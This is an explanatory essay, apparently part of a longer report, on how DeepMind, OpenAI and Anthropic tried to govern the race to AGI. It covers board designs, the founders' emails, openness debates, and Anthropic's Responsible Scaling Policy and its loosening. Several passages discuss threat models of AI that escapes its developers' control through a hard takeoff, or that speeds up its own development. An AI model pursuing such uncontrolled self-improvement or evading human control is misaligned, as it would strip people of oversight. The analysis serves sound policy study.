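The first step was to be a nine-member board: three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (the parent company Google created for itself in 2015) and three independents. Neither company could have won a vote without at least two of the independents. This was a much better design than the SpaceX gathering, because people outside both companies would have settled any dispute between them.

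It would still have depended on how independent those three were, and the review panel at DeepMind's health division is a discouraging example. Suleyman set up the panel of respected outsiders in 2016 to review the division's work with British hospitals. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. According to Hodson's sources, Bracken thought the panel was mostly window-dressing, and Suleyman had scoffed at a request to give members the powers of non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Members could not stop anything, but the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended the arrangement because they could speak publicly about whatever they found.

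The founders' second step was to plan to raise $5 billion from outside investors, because DeepMind could threaten to leave Google only if it could afford to. Hoffman pledged $1 billion, although he was one of the two guests Hassabis accused of betraying him at SpaceX. In 2017, DeepMind lost £282 million and spent £200 million on staff alone. Five billion dollars would have covered losses of that size for about thirteen years, but an independent DeepMind would also have had to pay for the computing power that Google supplied, just as the most advanced models were becoming much more expensive to train.

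Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google, and that the company could not let its best AI laboratory go or hand control of it to a board on which Alphabet held a third of the seats. The LessWrong review describes Pichai at around this time as rather short-sighted about what AI might become, but he saw enough value in it to refuse.

Pichai's objection is the part of the story that matters most to the premise that a lab's good intentions can survive a parent company. He could object without being careless about safety or even disagreeing with Hassabis about it. An owner only has to find the technology valuable, and every success made DeepMind more valuable. A lab that planned to prove itself first and bargain for independence later would therefore have a weaker position the more it succeeded.

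Even so, the talks got as far as a term sheet in 2018, an outline of a deal that usually does not bind either side. It provided for $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year, about four times DeepMind's loss in 2017. The deal would have given the founders the long-term guaranteed funding they most lacked, without their having to please Google each year.

The deal collapsed. Meanwhile, in November 2018, Google had announced its own health division and absorbed DeepMind's, which gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or services. DeepMind said that no contract would move without the hospitals' consent, and that the change did not allow Google to use the data in other products. But Google had shown that it could reorganise part of DeepMind when it wished, and in 2019 it was still DeepMind's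 sole shareholder.

Mallaby writes in the biography that lawyers and bankers spent three years pushing Google to let DeepMind go, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*. The founders had some leverage. Many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and might go to Facebook or Apple if they left. But Google could wait, because the founders would have lost its computers by walking out and had not yet received all their money from the sale. One of Hodson's sources said Alphabet had delayed those payments by two years.

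### Influence from the inside

Hassabis concluded from all this that "safety isn't about governance structures." He told Mallaby that even a board with real powers would probably fail to do the right thing in a crisis. He now thinks what matters is influence inside the company, and he has more of it than he did then because he runs all of Google's AI work.

This argument has some merit. The SpaceX board had impressive members and achieved nothing, and formal power is of little use if the people who hold it are divided or poorly informed. Someone who runs the research can also see problems early and decide what to build next, which an outside board that meets a few times a year cannot do.

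But the evidence is weaker than Hassabis suggests. The board that failed was full of rivals and had no independent majority. The nine-member board might have worked, but it never met. His conclusion also suits the position he ended up in.

The conditions of the sale are a partial test of how much people can achieve from the inside. The ban on military use mattered to Hassabis in 2014, but it did not last. DeepMind staff circulated an open letter against military contracts in 2024. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* (2026) recounts the resignation of Alex Turner, who had tried from within to stop Google from giving the US Department of War almost unrestricted use of its models, including for autonomous weapons. Turner had much less power than Hassabis. But if Hassabis opposed the deal, he lacked the influence to stop it, and if he had changed his mind, the safeguard had depended on his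 continued support.

This is why many readers find the verdict uncomfortable. Digitopoly calls it frightening that the preferences of a few decision-makers settle questions of safety, and expects readers who take the risks seriously to be incredulous. Mallaby, who admires Hassabis, told Axios that critics find him "messianic" and think his drive to win distorts DeepMind's mission. At Elixir, the games studio Hassabis ran before DeepMind, engineers stopped telling him what could not be done because they knew he would not accept it. The studio spent five years on a game that fell far short of its design, and closed in 2005. He has since said that a leader can "over-inspire people". He learned from the experience, but a safety arrangement that relies on one person's judgment also relies on others being willing to tell that person bad news.

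### "CERN-like"

Hassabis has not entirely given up the idea of one careful project. He discussed it with the video journalist Cleo Abram in the spring of 2026, in an interview that appears in Versolexis' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*. He would have liked the best scientists to develop AGI together in a "CERN-like effort", making sure that they understood each step before taking the next. This might have taken a decade or two longer. In the meantime, specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein structure predictor, could have helped to find new medicines, energy sources and materials. That would have answered the most obvious objection to going slowly, which is that sick people would wait longer for new treatments.

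CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a better model than the Manhattan Project in that it belongs to many states and publishes its results, so outsiders can check them. It also has the advantage over AI projects that no company expects to make a fortune by discovering a particle first.

In the same interview, Hassabis granted that the commercial race had brought two benefits. The public can use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, which gives society time to adjust. Millions of users also find faults that no internal test would reveal. The secluded research centre he had originally planned would have provided neither benefit.

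In an earlier podcast, Hassabis still called a "CERN for AI" the best path for the last few years before AGI, according to the notes in *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*. Waiting until then makes agreement harder. Bostrom argued for collaborating early because nobody yet knows who stands to gain most, whereas in the last few years the leaders will know. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is not persuaded, and points out that states more hostile to each other than the United States and China are today have agreed on nuclear non-proliferation.

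Hassabis's other recent proposals are for a world with many developers. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that the people who make AI should not all come from "20 square miles of the U.S." At Stanford in June, he warned of a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs and asked for regulation quick enough to keep up (McDowell, 2026). He has also proposed a governance structure that no lab's parent company could let lapse, a standards body for frontier AI within the US government. It would be modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers.

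## Why was OpenAI founded as a rival to DeepMind?

Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 largely because they expected Google, through DeepMind, to build AGI first, and they did not want Google to have it. They shared Hassabis's view of the stakes but disagreed with him about who should be in charge. Altman's first sketch of the project used one of the comparisons behind Hassabis's plan, a Manhattan Project for AI.

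Much of the evidence comes from private messages that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong, combines the court documents with messages that OpenAI published in 2024. The record is partial, since both sides had reasons to disclose some messages and not others, but the founders were not writing for the public.

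### The case for a second lab

On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he said, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, should organise the project, and he thought it could recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers. The technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and the staff would earn start-up-like rewards if the project succeeded. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

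Altman's message is only a few lines long, but his conclusion needs at least five premises:

1. Nobody can stop the development of AGI.
2. Google will probably build it first if no new competitor appears.
3. The world would be better off if the new project won instead.
4. The new project has a realistic chance of winning.
5. The new project does more good by competing than it does harm by adding to the race.

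Altman argued only that the project could win, since good researchers would join it. He took for granted that Google was ahead and unfit to lead, and he did not mention the harm that another competitor might do.

Any later founder can reuse this argument by replacing Google with the current leader. Each new lab also strengthens the argument by making it harder to believe that anyone could stop AGI. Founders judge for themselves whether it would be better for them to win, and *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) remarks that a group is likely to think itself unusually altruistic and careful about safety even when it is not.

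OpenAI's founders soon found a second use for the argument. In July 2017, Musk forwarded a news story about China's ambitions in AI. He warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and suggested that this might be a reason to change course. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed completely and thought OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project. Musk now has his own for-profit rival to OpenAI, xAI, as Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) points out.

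The premise about harm is the most doubtful of the five. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from OpenAI's early years, argues that a credible competitor close behind DeepMind makes it more dangerous than it would have been alone. The 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman supports this, since a strong new rival that dislikes the leader shortens the lead and adds to the enmity. The founders' best defence is that Google would have faced serious competition before long anyway. Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already doing AI research, though it is hard to know whether any of them would have set out to build AGI as early as OpenAI did.

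### "One mind to rule the world"

Musk distrusted two people at Google, Larry Page and Demis Hassabis. At the 2026 trial, Musk traced the whole founding of OpenAI to Page calling him a "specieist", according to Fortune (2026). Brockman testified that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?", as AIChief reported. In February 2016 Musk wrote to his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

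The emails contain little evidence for this reading of Hassabis. He did want a single project, but under collective governance. Musk's worry makes more sense if it was about the position rather than Hassabis himself, because whoever led a single successful project inside Google would have enormous power, and Google's owners might have more.

Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and was close to Musk, was also worried about Hassabis himself. In February 2018 she told Musk that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and that this was the only clearly good action she could see. Musk doubted that he could meaningfully slow Hassabis and suggested they talk by phone, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

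DeepMind treated OpenAI as a threat from the first day. On 11 December 2015, hours before OpenAI's announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. DeepMind's people were already cornering recruits at a research conference. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding staff's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. The hardest fight was over Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google. Musk testified that Page, Sergey Brin and Hassabis did everything they could to keep Sutskever, and that Page stopped speaking to Musk when they failed.

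In a passage quoted in the LessWrong review, Mallaby writes that believers in the singleton saw OpenAI's founding as "the Fall". A second lab with similar ideals was now competing for the people Hassabis had hoped to bring together. In 2018 Brockman said Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body for responsible AI, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". If two labs that both worried about AI distrusted even each other's attempts at cooperation, any hope that relied on trust between their leaders was already weak.

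### The same fear, turned on Musk

OpenAI's early plans did not spread control very widely either. In June 2015 Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future. But a foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was unclear. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar (the founder of eBay) and Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook), and Musk replied, "Agree on all".

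The question of control became urgent in 2017, when the founders realised how much computing power they would need. Sutskever reported that July that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips used for training AI, and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, had about 100,000. He thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, but a non-profit would struggle to raise even a fraction of that. So the founders began negotiating the creation of a for-profit company.

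Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares, according to Brockman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. He expected to have about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen, the least he would be comfortable with.

On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown them how much it mattered to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his concern that Hassabis might create one. They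 therefore thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

This was a serious objection to Musk's offer to give up control later. He would have had to do so just as the company was approaching AGI, when control was most valuable. Sutskever and Brockman did not think their power to resign would restrain him, because by then the company would matter more than any individual in it.

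They were nearly as blunt about Altman. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and admitted they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. They also criticised themselves for avoiding the subject of control because of the prospect of a financial return in two or three years.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said the others could start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

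### "Certain failure relative to Google"

Keeping the non-profit did not narrow the gap in computing power. On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had submitted 83, and the top universities 20 to 30 each. Within the hour Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that, without dramatic action, everyone except Google would become irrelevant.

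Brockman hoped OpenAI would grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, with custom hardware and a massive data centre. He also wanted to keep what he called the moral high ground by trying to remain a non-profit and putting more effort into safety. He wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should make clear it would not destroy the world in a race that stayed close until the end. A version of this appeared in OpenAI's charter that April, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan to grow in order to catch Google.

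Karpathy told Musk that DeepMind's operating costs were perhaps half a billion dollars a year, which Google could easily afford, and that he did not think OpenAI's funding could ever reach that scale. Publishing OpenAI's research might make things worse, because Google could copy any advance at once and apply it with far more computing power. He also saw drawbacks in turning OpenAI into an ordinary business, since building a product would take attention away from research and investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla and pay for the research by selling self-driving cars.

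Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman on 1 February, adding that only Tesla could "hold a candle to Google", and even Tesla would probably not become a counterweight. He left OpenAI's board that month. In December he said that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

All of them now accepted that a counterweight to Google had to be nearly as rich as Google. Musk, who had set out to keep AGI away from a large company, proposed that his own large company pay for it. OpenAI chose outside investors instead, and in March 2019 it created a company, controlled by the non-profit, that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that in May 2026 a jury found Musk had sued too late over this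 change. The judge dismissed his claims without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

### Many AIs or a few

OpenAI's founders also planned to counter concentrated power by giving the technology away. When they announced the organisation in December 2015, Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that people disagreed over whether it was better to have many AIs or a small number, and that many was probably better. Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence, but said they would be open source and "useable by everyone instead of useable by, say, just Google". When Levy asked whether this would also help a Dr. Evil, Altman replied that most people are good, so many AIs could together contain the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could contain a single AI far more powerful than the rest.

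Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quoted this exchange a few days later in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and argued that Musk and Altman had overlooked the main danger. They were discussing who would use a superintelligence, as if it were sure to obey. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, because skipping the tests is quicker. People had always hoped the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his designs while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the AI on.

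The argument assumes that powerful AI is difficult to control and that there will be a "hard takeoff", the sharp jump in ability that Yudkowsky had also feared. Alexander granted that if AI improved slowly, there would probably be many systems of roughly equal ability, and OpenAI's approach would then make the most sense. AI has improved fairly gradually since he wrote, which weakens his case but does not show that later systems will be easy to control.

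Alexander also thought people exaggerated the danger of concentration. He argued that if AI made a company powerful slowly, the government would notice and intervene, much as it threatened to break up Microsoft. If the company gained power too fast for any government to respond, that would be a hard takeoff, the scenario in which publishing the designs is most dangerous. This argument holds only if the government is willing to act and would not itself abuse the technology.

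The essay reached OpenAI quickly. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out in the court documents sent it to Musk and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever answered the same morning that it would make sense to "start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

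This wasn't quite a change of mind. In a June 2015 message, Altman had already anticipated an ongoing discussion about what to open-source, and in November he had planned to require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity. Brockman told a fact-checker for *Wired* in March 2016 that OpenAI might hold back dangerous technology. But Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, a much stronger promise than the founders were making to one another.

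### What openness does to a lead

Bostrom treated the question more carefully in his paper, published in *Global Policy* in 2017. He separated the control problem, how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, how to ensure that the people it empowers use it for the common good. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman were among the people he thanked for comments.

He thought openness about code and science was probably harmful for the control problem. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. In a close race, the leader would lose its lead if it took another six months to build and test safeguards after finishing the rest of the system. It would also lose its lead if a safeguard made its AI run a hundred times slower. And the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that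 one will go ahead without any safeguards.

He was also unconvinced that many AIs would keep one another in check. Systems built from the same published code might all share the same flaw. He noted that competition among many humans did little for the other hominid species, and AIs that balance each other might likewise fail to serve human interests.

On the political problem, openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits, as Musk and Altman wanted. But Bostrom described a case in which openness could make a monopoly more likely. Suppose that AGI requires k key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. The chance that a group of n researchers finds all of them within y years is (1 − e^(−rny))^k. With r at 1% and ten years to work, a group of ten is about 6.6 times as likely as a lone researcher to find one missing idea, but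 about 13,000 times as likely to find five. Secrecy therefore favours large groups. If everyone publishes until only one idea is missing, a small group has a much better chance of finding it and taking control of the future. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and it matters only if ideas are scarcer than computing power. Sutskever's and Karpathy's emails suggest that by 2017 OpenAI's own researchers were more worried about computing power.

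In Gan's model, by contrast, labs slow down when they publish everything at once. Much of the difference comes from who is in the race. Gan assumes a fixed number of labs that all recognise the danger, while Bostrom expects openness to bring in new competitors, some of them careless. Gan's result could hold among a few like-minded companies but fail once outsiders can use what they publish.

Bostrom supported some kinds of openness. He considered openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else, and he thought labs that were open about their goals would find it easier to trust one another. Even openness about science might do little harm early on, since the information would spread anyway before the final stage. A lab could start open and close later, as Sutskever had proposed, but it would lose much of the political benefit of openness, because a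 policy it can reverse is not "a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI".

### Access and control

Not everyone who worried about AI safety sided with Alexander and Bostrom. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He wanted public opinion to be overwhelmingly against secret, large-scale AI projects. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported disagreement about openness within the AI safety community and thought the fear of concentrating the power to create AGI was justified.

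Altman still describes the choice much as he did in 2015. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that either "a small handful of companies" will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, which he believes is much better. He wants OpenAI to make "truly general AI" available as widely as it can. But OpenAI is now one of the handful, and its customers can use its models but have no say in how it trains them or what it permits. Altman acknowledges part of this difficulty when he writes that democratic processes, and not just AI labs, should settle the key decisions, though he does not explain how. He also expects that OpenAI may sometimes have to give users less power in order to make society more resilient.

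Advocates of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, want to disperse control as well as access. A company that sells access to a model can raise the price, change the rules or cut off a customer, but it can't take back a model that people have already copied. Releasing the weights is therefore the kind of irreversible commitment that Bostrom found missing from a policy of temporary openness. But nobody can then withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

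Supporters of dispersed control mainly deny that a few labs can be trusted or checked, and that their good intentions will survive money and power. Sutskever and Brockman's email is good evidence for this view because they knew the founders well and wanted the project to succeed. Some would object even to a lab that met both conditions, because they believe that being careful with a dangerous machine does not give anyone the right to decide what it is for.

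Alexander and Bostrom could accept most of that. They did not argue that the leading labs were trustworthy, and Alexander already feared that various Dr. Amorals led the teams in front. But they objected that publishing the methods would let more developers reach the frontier and erase any lead a careful developer had. How much weight to give each danger depends largely on how quickly AI improves and how hard it is to control. The most difficult combination is gradual progress with AI that remains hard to control, because it gives companies time to accumulate power and careless developers time to catch up.

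## Did Anthropic slow the race or add to it?

Anthropic has done both, at different times. Its founders left OpenAI in late 2020 because they did not trust its leaders with the technology, and in 2022 they held back a chatbot that could have come out before ChatGPT. By 2024 the company was selling one of the most capable models in the world, and in late 2026 it is at or near the front of the field. It is harder to say whether its rivals have copied enough of its precautions to make up for the speed it added to the race.

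### Leaving OpenAI

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its vice president for research. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME, credits him with helping to discover the scaling laws, which showed that AI systems improve when developers train them with more data and computing power, even without new algorithms. This worried Amodei because it suggested that any developer with enough money, however careless, could reach the frontier.

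He had nevertheless pushed OpenAI to follow it quickly. The journalist Karen Hao reports in a book on OpenAI that he wanted the company to scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them to lengthen its lead. For GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues preferred smaller steps. OpenAI got its lead but also attracted attention, and after it began offering access to GPT-3 that June, DeepMind put more resources into large language models too.

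Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year. Seven more OpenAI staff soon joined them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the group thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and didn't trust them to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Amodei and Sam Altman. Amodei told Perrigo only that the founders trusted one another and shared the same values, and he declined to say whether he had distrusted anyone at OpenAI.

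Some of OpenAI's most senior researchers now distrusted its founders, as those founders had earlier distrusted Hassabis. Leaders who shared the same fears could not trust one another even inside one company, so a group of trusted labs was going to be hard to build.

Anthropic tried to protect itself from its investors. It is a public benefit corporation, so its board may weigh a public mission against shareholders' returns. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares, can elect and dismiss some of the directors, and in 2024 the number it chose was due to rise from one of five to three. Perrigo points out that power still rests with a small group that answers to nobody outside. But Anthropic's founders, unlike DeepMind's, built their safeguards into the company before it had owners who might object.

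### Two reasons to build frontier models

Anthropic's first argument, made in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, was that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers who stayed away from such models could spend years on the wrong problems. The essay acknowledged the danger that safety research might speed up the technology it was meant to make safe.

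The other argument, which Amodei calls the "race to the top", was about influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them, that responsible practices attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to match those practices, and that detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. Amodei asks recruits who join because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

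These arguments differ in how close to the frontier a lab needs to be. A lab can study dangerous behaviour in a model that is a few months behind the best one. It can also set an example from that position, but Amodei thinks the example is more powerful when the leader sets it, and he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Anthropic also faced financial pressure to compete. Claude 3, its main model of 2024, cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and Amodei expected that year's frontier models to cost about $1 billion. A company that has to earn such sums needs a product that customers will choose over its rivals', so staying slightly behind on purpose would probably always have been hard.

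### The chatbot Anthropic kept to itself

Anthropic, which then had about fifty employees, finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. The model was far more powerful than any chatbot Amodei had seen. He feared that releasing it would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he kept it for internal safety testing. The race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

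Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him in 2024 that he suspected it had been right, "but it's not totally clear-cut". He compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better by cooperating. He wanted to change the incentives so that companies would not face that choice. His view does not seem to have changed since. Singh writes in *Anthropic*, a November 2026 article, that before the company's stock market listing the founders told investors they were prepared to make the same decision again.

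Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in 2022 is some of the best evidence that a lab can keep to its good intentions when it could make a fortune by abandoning them, at least if it is small and has sympathetic backers such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who had also backed DeepMind. But the decision gained only about three months. Very few companies could have released such a chatbot in 2022, but a release by any one of them was enough to make Anthropic's restraint irrelevant. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun to release Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

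### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

Some people believed Anthropic had a general policy of this kind. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalls a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Gwern understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, but release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to move first. Moskovitz also came away from talking to Amodei believing that Anthropic was committed to not advancing the frontier.

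Anthropic's first releases fitted this description. Claude 2 could take in unusually long documents but was otherwise clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Then, in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as the most capable public AI system by some measures, ahead of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

Several Anthropic employees later discussed this with a member of the AI safety community at a social event. Some said that staying behind had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been the company's working strategy a couple of years earlier. *Core Views* partly supports them. It promised to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", but it did not promise to stay behind other labs.

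In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, former employee Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, after the release of Claude 3, so the account of the early years must be second-hand.

Most likely, Amodei described a real intention in 2022, at least two listeners took it for a promise, and the intention later changed. Or he may have been vaguer than he should have been with people whose support he needed. Gwern wrote down the recollection only later, and no document shows which explanation is right. In either case, a rival or an investor had little to rely on, because a company can change an unwritten intention without telling anyone.

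### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023, Anthropic made a public promise by publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy rested on if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of the third version. If a model became capable enough to give serious help with, say, making biological weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later.

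GovAI's independent analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, confirms that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing both development and deployment if safeguards weren't ready in time. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

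The policy led Anthropic to build classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, to meet the ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025. But Anthropic also loosened several of the policy's requirements. According to its page on the policy's revisions (Anthropic, 2026), it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six in October 2024, after finishing one round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. The same month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic gave technical reasons for each change, and other revisions added requirements, such as a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research.

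The rewrite of February 2026 was more fundamental. Anthropic gave three reasons for it:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
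- One company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

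Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already contained an appendix that lists what the company will do in response to its competitors. In the first two cases below, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers for at most five times the cost, or one that helps double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
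|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that theirs are safe | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay as needed until it does |
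| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the case in which several labs are close together and at least one of them is careless. The models of AI races were written to describe this case, and Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in it. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not oblige it to pause. The commitment that applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead may not help much either, because labs keep their strongest models internal for a time, and Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was close.

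A good argument for the change is that a leader taking more precautions than its lead allows may lose to a less careful competitor. But if each company's systems are dangerous on their own, one company's pause removes one source of danger even if the others continue.

Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise before competition had forced it to, writing that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Withdrawing a promise in advance may be more honest than breaking it under pressure. Still, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, had warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments of this kind "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and this one lasted less than two and a half years.

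### Did rivals follow?

Anthropic hoped its policy would lead other companies to adopt similar ones, and in 2026 it judged that this part of the plan had worked. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some developers also built classifiers against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

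The order of events fits the race to the top, but it would be much the same if all three labs had been responding to the same pressure. ChatGPT had alarmed regulators. Amodei testified before US senators in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, and Altman was giving similar warnings. A company that expects regulation has good reason to write its own rules first, whether or not a competitor has done so. Once the law requires a framework, a lab's having one is no longer evidence that it followed Anthropic's example.

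Amodei's story about recruits is better evidence of how the influence might work, because it concerns specific practices that a competitor could lose staff over, but it is his own account. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that applicants may praise a practice partly to seem a good cultural fit, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

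In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The practice was unusual, and OpenAI made a similar commitment only after Anthropic did. Zvi says neither company has delivered everything it promised, because open access would expose trade secrets. Competitors may therefore copy a safety practice but leave out the parts that would harm them most.

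### The case against a third lab

Critics argue that Anthropic has sped up the race, whatever it has done for safety. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there, thinks it did so by advancing the frontier, by giving Chinese developers a stronger model whose outputs they could train their own models on, and by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Zarkesh credits Anthropic for its safety research, its work on regulation and some costly decisions, but is no longer confident that the world is better off because Anthropic exists.

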